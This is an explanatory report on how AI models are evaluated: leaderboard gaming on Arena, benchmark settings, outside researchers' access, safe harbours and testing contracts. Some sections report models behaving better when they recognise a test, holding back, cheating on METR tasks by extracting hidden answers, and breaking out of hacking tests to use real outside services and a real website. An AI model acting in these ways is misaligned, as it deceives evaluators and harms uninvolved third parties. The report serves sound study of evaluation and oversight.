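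To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena conversations respectively. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
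|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, but the models did slightly worse on general knowledge. They had become better at the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask without becoming more capable overall.

Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result is not evidence of how people would vote. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But that figure measures agreement across many models, and a model trained to do well on one might not gain as much on the other. The experiment is good evidence that the data is useful, though it is a poor guide to how many Arena points a model would gain from it.

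Another reason to think the data would help on Arena itself is that questions recur there. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January.

Cohere had an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies that benefited most from these arrangements. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's model less often than rival models. The study also had co-authors at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other universities. Arena has an interest in defending its ranking, and its reply on secrecy is not entirely consistent. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but also promises that a future version will "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants.

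### A special version of Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. This puzzled users, who thought it was worse than some lower-ranked models. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released publicly.

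Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect and added the model's public version to the site.

The voters may well have preferred the special version, but their votes were evidence about a model the public could not use. More votes would have made the score more precise but no more relevant to the released model.

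Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun's remark is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, but it does not establish which scores were affected or by how much. Listing scores from several versions under one name also misleads readers. If one version writes well and another is good at mathematics, the table implies that a single model does both, when no such model is available.

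### Arena's new rules and new investors

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither, but it changed how it labels scores. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from 2025, a score was "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, and it stayed provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking a score "preliminary" if Arena had tested the model anonymously at all. The new label covers more models, but it lasts until there are "enough" fresh votes, and Arena doesn't specify how many.

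The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a variant before the test is complete. If a model joins the public ranking shortly before release, however, the developer must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had complained that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

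Arena openly shares conversations from these private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't break any rules, and developers that test more variants get more data.

Arena has become a large business. In January 2026, the investment firm Felicis and UC Investments led a $150 million round that valued it at $1.7 billion (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project began now has a financial stake in it. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

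Most of the companies at the top of Arena's ranking are also its potential customers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena's revenue comes from selling detailed analyses of its visitors' votes to AI developers and other businesses, and that its annualized sales had reached $100 million by June. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

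Arena therefore has a reason to keep private testing convenient for large developers. There is no public evidence that it changes scores to please them. It publishes the code that calculates the ranking, some of the votes and a log of changes to its methods, which would make some kinds of favouritism hard to hide. But outsiders cannot use this material to check the private tests, because Arena gives those results only to the developer.

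### How settings move a score

On most benchmarks the developer runs the test itself and chooses the settings, which can vary even for a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs differ in how the instructions are worded and in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Epoch ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with several of these combinations, and the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent.

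With only 198 questions, chance alone could produce a range like that, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same settings. The wording of the instructions probably matters little for current models on tests of this kind. But a developer that ran the test several times and published the best run would get a higher score from the variation, just as it would by testing many versions of a model on Arena.

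Developers can also count a model's attempts in different ways. A model that solves a mathematics problem in 40 per cent of its attempts has an average score of 40 per cent. Under pass@5, which counts the problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct, its expected score is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92 per cent. Majority voting takes the most common answer from many attempts. If the model's wrong answers are all different, the vote will almost always pick the right one. For AIME, an American school mathematics contest, OpenAI used a vote over 64 attempts for its model o1 and 8 for o3. For GPT-5, it apparently dropped voting and let the model use tools.

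That example comes from *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026). Benjamin Arnav wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test the company has since abandoned, and while working on it he noticed how often developers had changed the way they ran the test.

| Models | How the developer ran SWE-bench Verified | Attempts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with three tools | Not stated |
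| Claude Opus 4.5 | All tasks, with two tools and apparently without extended reasoning | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With extended reasoning | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 of the 500 tasks | 4, where stated |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all tasks, with three tools | 10 |

Arnav concludes that hardly any of these scores are comparable, but some of the differences in method matter much more than others. Averaging 25 attempts instead of 5 makes a score more precise without raising it on average, while leaving out tasks can raise it. A model that solves 80 per cent of 477 tasks would score between 76.3 and 80.9 per cent on the full 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. According to Epoch, OpenAI left those tasks out because it had trouble running them, not because its models failed them. Still, the possible error is larger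 than many of the leads companies have advertised.

Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified at its "high" reasoning setting and 77.9 per cent at "xhigh", as Willison noted when the model came out. Users who choose a cheaper setting will not get the headline performance. One simple remedy, shown in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is to include the reasoning setting in a model's name. Arena now often does this, and lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max".

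The software around the model usually has the largest effect on its score. According to Epoch, switching this software changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent.

Arnav, who has seen launches from inside a company, gives an innocent explanation for many of the changes. A company may plan ten attempts, lose three to a technical fault in the last week and report five because everyone is waiting to launch. But readers see only the final score, and the company has little reason to delay a launch for a rerun that might lower the score.

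### When outsiders get a different score

Outsiders can check a developer's score by running the test themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch found that developers' scores match those from independent runs. This is reassuring, since developers could easily have exaggerated their scores on such a well-known test. Independent results differ more from developers' scores on tests of agents, where the software and tools matter most, and on tests run with different amounts of computing. A difference in computing may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath.

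Developers often reply that an outsider's lower score shows only that the outsider did not bring out the model's full ability. There is good support for this. OpenAI reports that its models do up to 3 per cent better on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface than through the older one that many testers use. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with simulated customers. Both companies want people to use their own interfaces, but Epoch's experiments point the same way. When it ran open-weight models on several hosting companies' computers, some hosts cut replies short or returned nothing. One host, reached through OpenRouter, did not receive the correct instruction about how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three settings. (OpenRouter, which sells access to these hosts,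 paid for part of the work.)

Most of these faults lower scores, so an outside result below the developer's is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated, unless the tester can show that the model was working properly. University groups are especially prone to this problem because finding such faults takes time and money. Epoch often has to try several hosts before it can reproduce a known score.

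But the developers' reply has limits. Software that a company has tuned for one benchmark may not help its model on other work, and a customer with only the ordinary interface will get results closer to the outsider's.

Which score is more useful depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models needs results from the same software with the same limits. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the best result anyone can get, since an attacker will look for the best tools. Arnav suggests that an outside organisation run each test twice, once with standard software and once with the company's own, and publish both numbers. This would cost more, but comparing the numbers would show how much of a score comes from the company's software.

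### Results that developers leave out

Developers also decide which subjects to report on. The survey by Reuel and colleagues gives the best measure of the gaps, covering seven subjects: bias, offensive or sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content. On the survey's scale of 0 to 3, developers' own reports scored far lower than third-party work and were behind on all seven subjects. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between developers and countries, developers' odds of a higher grade were about 9 times lower on the subject with the smallest gap and more than 100 times lower on the one with the largest.

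The averages hide large differences between companies:

| Developer | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Some of the authors had worked on models in the survey, but there is little sign that they favoured their own organisations. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, where several of them work, averaged only 0.43 and 0.61.

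Reporting on some subjects has worsened. The average grade for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The first average covers only four models and the second covers eleven, from a different mix of companies, so the drop partly reflects newcomers that never reported much. But established companies also cut back. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague statements for its latest release in the survey. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. The average grade for bias did rise again in the last quarter the survey covered.

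Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models to find out why. One said the company played down bias "given the current political climate". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies worried about looking bad "just don't report anything". Offensive content got the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to business customers' fear of embarrassment. Ten people cannot represent the industry, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports, and an employee has little to gain by admitting that a company keeps quiet to protect its image.

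A grade of zero does not show whether a company hid a bad result or never ran the test. Companies have a better excuse for not reporting privacy risks or working conditions, because nobody has agreed on a good way to measure them. That excuse does not apply to environmental costs, which several developers used to report in detail.

Outsiders cannot estimate a model's carbon emissions by testing it. They need to know how much computing its training took and where the electricity came from. Even developers sometimes don't know the source of the electricity. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power will not reveal the zip codes of their data centres.

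## How researchers get access to the models they test

Most researchers outside an AI company use its models through the same interface as its customers. A few get more access, such as a version without safeguards, a view of the model's reasoning or permission to retrain it. Each of these lets them answer questions they otherwise could not.

### From the public interface to the weights

A university group can test whether a model could break into a company's computer network by giving the model a practice network through the public interface and counting how often it gets in. This fairly tests what customers can do with the product, but a refusal reveals little about the model's skill, and the results come too late to affect the release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on how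 many requests a user can send may leave evaluators with too few results for reliable statistics.

Free credits pay for more attempts, which matter most when testing for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100, a group that makes 50 attempts has a roughly 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of never seeing it. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5 per cent. But credits do not help with refusals, because the group is still testing the same public version.

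To get past the refusals, the group needs a version with fewer safeguards. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The group can then measure hacking skill directly and compare this version with the public one to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the danger. If the model fails, though, the group still doesn't know why.

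Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. The full reasoning trace can help researchers explain a failure. It may show that the model misunderstood the task, or that it suspected it was being tested and held back. But a model can also hold back without writing about it, so finding no mention of this in the trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

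Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If the model fails to break into the practice network but succeeds after training on a few dozen solutions for other networks, it probably had most of the skill already. Anyone else who can retrain the model could bring out the same skill, so fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. The more examples the group uses, the less clear it is whether the training revealed a skill or taught it.

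Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same category of access as seeing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and the first word of its reply shows whether it has agreed. Testers who saw only the replies would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it agree at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95. If they could also see the probabilities, they could read the figure of 0.001 from a single request. Longer behaviour is harder to measure this way, because a model can word the same plan in many ways.

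Researchers can look for the causes of a model's behaviour if they have its weights or an interface that exposes its internal calculations. They can search for internal activity that accompanies lying, suppress it and see whether the model acts differently. But they can't learn from the weights which of the company's own test results are missing from the system card, or which employees can use the version without safeguards.

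Researchers sometimes need internal documents, or staff who will answer questions, but a company may give only a short assurance. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This took little effort and revealed no secrets, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

### How much access, and for how long

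Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies, reasoning traces, checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Methods of the internal tests, settings of the finished product | At least 20 |
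| 3 | Full view of internal activity, freer forms of fine-tuning, the classifiers themselves | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

They call the whole first level black-box access, although many people reserve that term for ordinary replies.

In their view, the first level suits a minor update, and the third suits a model so much more capable than its predecessor that the decision to release it depends on the tests. They think leading developers could offer the second level today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried the deepest methods on a closed model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had let the British and American government institutes examine several versions of their safeguards and details of how they worked. The levels are based on what companies have made public, so some evaluators may get more access in private.

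Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't build new ones or rerun those that failed. Deeper access is also of limited use, because an evaluator who receives hundreds of pages of internal results on Monday and has to report on Friday won't get through most of them. But if testing lasts four weeks, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results describe a version it never releases.

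### Models that recognise a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If such a model then behaves better than usual, the test makes it look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outsiders can no longer test properly for deception without seeing and changing what happens inside a model.

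Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to study whether the model behaves differently when its reasoning mentions being in a test. When they removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that o3 behaves better when its reasoning mentions a test. Nobody could have run the experiment through the public interface, because customers can't edit a model's reasoning.

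Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to see internal activity by default wherever they have reason to suspect such awareness. It also wants them to get whatever access a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

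Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from these changes. Most of its evidence also comes from developers' own research or from joint work with them. This evidence shows that deeper access is useful, but not that outsiders would use it to find things a company's staff had missed. Researchers may also misinterpret a pattern in a model's internal activity as recognition of a test. But Apollo is right about the central difficulty, which is that an evaluator who sees only ordinary replies can hardly distinguish a safe model from one that is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

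Plenty of research requires only a model's replies, not deeper access. For example, a group can test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English by collecting a large number of its replies in both languages.

### What a university researcher can get

Most university researchers do not reach even the first of the three levels. They can buy access as customers do, or apply for free credits.

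OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits to spend on any of its public models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains that applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, in a country where the company offers API access. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who applies in early April may therefore not receive credits until July or August. The credits last a year and "cannot be extended or renewed", though researchers can apply again. Researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them.

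Anthropic also gives $1,000, occasionally more, but only for work on AI safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says that the company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not explain rejections. The programme "does not provide access to non-standard or nonpublic models" and does not cover fine-tuning.

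The number of tests a researcher can run for $1,000 depends on the type of test. At one cent a reply, $1,000 pays for 100,000 answers to short questions. Long tasks with agents could plausibly cost $20 an attempt, so the same money would pay for only 50 attempts. That would probably be too few to observe a behaviour that occurs once in 100 attempts.

OpenAI's newer *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* program gives approved faculty members and postdoctoral researchers three ChatGPT subscriptions for up to a year. It is for people who use ChatGPT in their research, in fields from biology to mathematics. For large tests of a model, a chat subscription is a poor substitute for API credits.

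### Rules that get in the way of testing

Researchers in both credit programmes must follow the same rules as customers. OpenAI tells them they are "still bound to our Usage Policies". Anthropic says that they "do not receive exemption from our Usage Policy", and that it will act "whenever an organization's prompt activity hits our violation rate thresholds". Safety researchers can reach such a threshold just by doing their job, because testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests means sending it many of them.

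OpenAI invites researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. An appeal may restore the account, but a doctoral student suspended in the middle of an experiment can still lose weeks of work.

Anthropic offers researchers two ways around the rules its customers follow. Those who look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, can apply to a programme that rewards them for what they find, but everyone who joins must sign a non-disclosure agreement. People who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them. The exemption route is practical because the employee can vouch for them, but it means that people with colleagues at Anthropic get the most freedom to attack Claude. A critic with no contacts there has to follow the customers' rules or sign the agreement.

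### When access ends

Scientists check a surprising result by repeating the experiment, but they can repeat one on a closed model only while the developer keeps the model available. Suppose a team reports in March that a model gives women worse financial advice than men, and the developer retires the model in September. A second team can test the model's successor, but if they find no difference, they can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem or the first team made a mistake.

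Credits also expire, and none of the credit and grant programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, renews automatically.

Governments can also cut off researchers' access. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many university groups include people of several nationalities, so such a ban can leave some members of a laboratory with access and others without it. The ban also shows that a government can prevent a developer from keeping a promise of access.

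Researchers who use open-weight models avoid most of these problems. They need no permission to run tests, and they can fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and keep a copy to test again in ten years. Much of what researchers know about the value of the deepest access comes from open models. The government institutes also used an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for their first joint test in 2024.

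The strongest models are closed, so a dangerous new ability may well appear first in a model that outsiders can't download. Methods developed on open models may work on closed ones, but specific findings may not hold for them, because companies train and protect their models differently. Even outsiders who have a model's weights may not know what data the developer trained it on. The largest open models also need several expensive processors, which many universities lack.

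### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out the proposal. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend or restrict the researchers' accounts. Researchers need both because a company that doesn't sue can still close the account an experiment depends on.

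The technical safe harbour is harder to grant because companies suspend accounts to stop criminals, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, companies would let others authorise researchers' accounts, so that they would not choose who tests their models.

Some of the same people reviewed the policies of seven leading developers for Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI called the policies "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". The reviewers were campaigning for a change, but anyone can check their findings against the companies' terms. The terms can discourage research even if a company never enforces them, since a cautious university lawyer may advise against a project based on the wording alone.

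People who look for flaws in ordinary software have better protection than people who test AI models. In 2022 the US Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy may not cover tests of how an AI model behaves.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that helps other firms collect reports of security flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. A client that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere with it. The client also promises not to sue, even if the researcher gets around technical protections, and to confirm that the work was authorised if someone else sues the researcher.

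The statement covers the legal half of the 2024 proposal well, but it does not mention suspensions. An exemption from the terms should prevent suspension for breaking them, but an automatic system may close the account before anyone checks the exemption. The statement also gives training on an AI system to create a competing product as an example of possible bad faith, which leaves some doubt about whether it protects academics who release small models trained on a large model's replies.

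HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default for new clients, but companies have to opt in separately to the one for AI research.

Anthropic has its own safe harbour, but it is narrow. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in its websites and software in good faith, and it alone decides who qualifies. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic still asks people to report jailbreaks, but the policy does not protect the testing used to find them.

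In May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne had the safe harbour for security research, but its entry for the AI version was blank. Anthropic then moved the programme to a new bug bounty, which may have different safe harbour settings. It has also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

OpenAI selects and commissions outside testers for its own red teaming, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. CyberScoop reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to a request for comment on HackerOne's plan. Neither company's credit programme includes the technical safe harbour that the 2024 proposal called for.

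### The developers' case for limits

Developers worry that outsiders could steal a model, misuse it, expose private information or cause an accident. Charnock and colleagues note that even partial access may let someone work out details of a model's size and design, if they see enough of its word probabilities. A version without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal who stole an evaluator's password. Training data can contain personal information about people who never agreed to let outside researchers read it.

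Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make such worries more precise. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, after consulting 39 experts, including some from AI companies and evaluators. Their matrix compares six types of access, from sending questions to using the computers that run the model, with seven risks:

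- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen logins
- access that continues after it should have ended

The matrix gives an approximate severity for each combination. Hurel and colleagues then suggest countermeasures and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should carry them out.

A shared list like this makes it harder for a company to refuse access by citing vague security concerns. A company that fears stolen logins, for example, can require more secure logins instead of cancelling the test. However, the ratings are experts' judgements rather than counts of past incidents. Google, which has its own models to protect, also supported the project.

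Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of the risks with measures already common in other industries. Evaluators can study a model through an interface that does not release the weights, use accounts that expire, and read sensitive documents on the company's premises. Their view seems right for most tests, but these measures take staff time, which a company about to launch a model may be reluctant to spare.

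Accidents became a more pressing concern in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes two in which models went beyond the limits of hacking tests run by outside organisations. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them used real outside services without authorisation. There were 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The institute detected the activity three days after the evaluation started and contained it within about an hour.

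In the second case, the security company Irregular meant to keep its test offline but set it up incorrectly. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into the real site. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for models with fewer safeguards.

The website's owners had nothing to do with the test, so this accident is a stronger reason to limit outsiders' access than a company's wish to protect its secrets. But both accidents resulted largely from how the testers had set up their tests, and a developer's own staff could make similar mistakes. The accidents are a better argument for isolating tests properly than for denying outsiders access. However, a small university group is less likely than a government institute to have good security monitoring, and a developer can reasonably ask for it before supplying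 a model that will attack computers on request.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

Some groups help design a test but depend on others to run it. Adan and colleagues studied this in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, they recorded who designed the test and who controlled the computing power, data, money and access to models that it needed. Three researchers classified every project separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

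| Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one, not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |
| African team | No models run | 2 | Only over their written analysis |

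The three teams in the third row wrote or adapted tests for African languages and published their results freely, but they relied on temporary support. IrokoBench combined five short-term sources of money and computing. Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. None of the three had a lasting arrangement for repeating its tests on new models.

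Sunbird AI in Uganda and a group of South African universities worked with models they could train or adapt themselves, so no AI developer could cut off their access. The work did not take enormous resources. Sunbird's study of speech recognition used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation, and the South African group used university computers and some rented ones.

Teams that controlled only the design of their tests were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as the team's own resource but a company's credits as only partly the team's own, which favours teams with grants. Twelve projects are too few for statistics, and the sample includes only projects with good public records. Even so,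 the cases show that a group can write excellent test questions and still be unable to run them again.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division in three joint tests by government institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. For the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The AI graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the graders.

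No record shows Canada running models in any of the three tests either, so poverty does not fully explain the division of work. The published reports do not describe how the institutes decided on it, and both countries may have preferred the roles they had.

Adan and colleagues want the organisers of joint tests to give every participant direct access to the models, and developers to offer renewable access for several years. Security staff may object, because access that never ends is one of the risks in RUSI's matrix. A developer could satisfy both sides by guaranteeing access for several years but issuing a new login for each round of tests.

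## What contracts say about secrecy and publication

Before an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model, the developer usually asks for a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep certain information secret. This agreement largely determines what the public learns from the test. The public rarely sees these agreements, partly because evaluators may have to keep the terms secret too.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

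OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025, in the same post that explains how it pays them. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so some evaluators may have different terms. Two use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and the third mentions a "Researcher", which suggests they come from at least two kinds of contract.

The supplier terms require the evaluator to keep confidential anything it learns about OpenAI through the work, including programming techniques, customers and finances. The evaluator's own "work product" is also confidential, so it can't freely share its scores, notes or draft report, even if they contain nothing that OpenAI supplied. It must also keep the terms of the agreement secret, so it can't show readers the clause that limits what it publishes. The confidentiality rules exempt information that is already public, that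 the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else.

A separate clause lets the evaluator use its work for research, academic publication and teaching on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. Under the clause, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator "created or discovered" by using one.

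Suppose a university group writes 100 chemistry questions and an unreleased model answers 70 of them correctly. The group owns the questions because it had them before the test. But the replies are outputs of an unreleased model, and the score of 70 per cent is work product. The group needs OpenAI's approval to publish even the score. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's decision and do not limit its reasons for refusing.

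The researcher terms allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but the researcher must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts mentions voluntary warnings, so an evaluator who found an urgent danger and wanted to alert a government might need OpenAI's permission, unless another part of the contract or a whistleblower law protected the evaluator.

### What changes when the model is released

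Under OpenAI's supplier terms, a model is non-public if the company has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A result that is secret in March can therefore lose that protection when the model is released in April. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots". The checkpoint that the evaluator tested may never become public if OpenAI keeps adjusting the model afterwards, and a version without safeguards almost certainly never will.

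The two kinds of contract differ most over released models. The researcher terms let someone doing non-commercial research publish results from the public version without asking OpenAI, while the supplier terms still require the evaluator to submit its work for approval. The researcher's duty of confidentiality also ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets.

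Limits on publication matter a great deal to academics, who need publications to earn degrees and get jobs. If OpenAI refuses to let a doctoral student publish results from a checkpoint, the student can repeat the tests on the public model, which takes more credits and a few months. That works for many questions about bias or accuracy, but not for questions that require the version without safeguards. Waiting two years is a poor alternative because models improve so quickly.

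Researchers can avoid these restrictions by testing only public models, which they can do without signing a contract with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports on particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and 3 with no company involvement. Those 3 covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, so METR has seldom worked independently of the American companies whose unreleased models it also wants to see.

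### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June 2026. The evaluation reports, embarrassingly for OpenAI, that METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

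The cheating also undermined METR's main measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated this at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI let METR publish all of this, which is good evidence that OpenAI does not use its right of approval to remove every unwelcome finding.

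OpenAI had also asked for changes to METR's report on GPT-5 the year before. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none affected METR's conclusions or tone.

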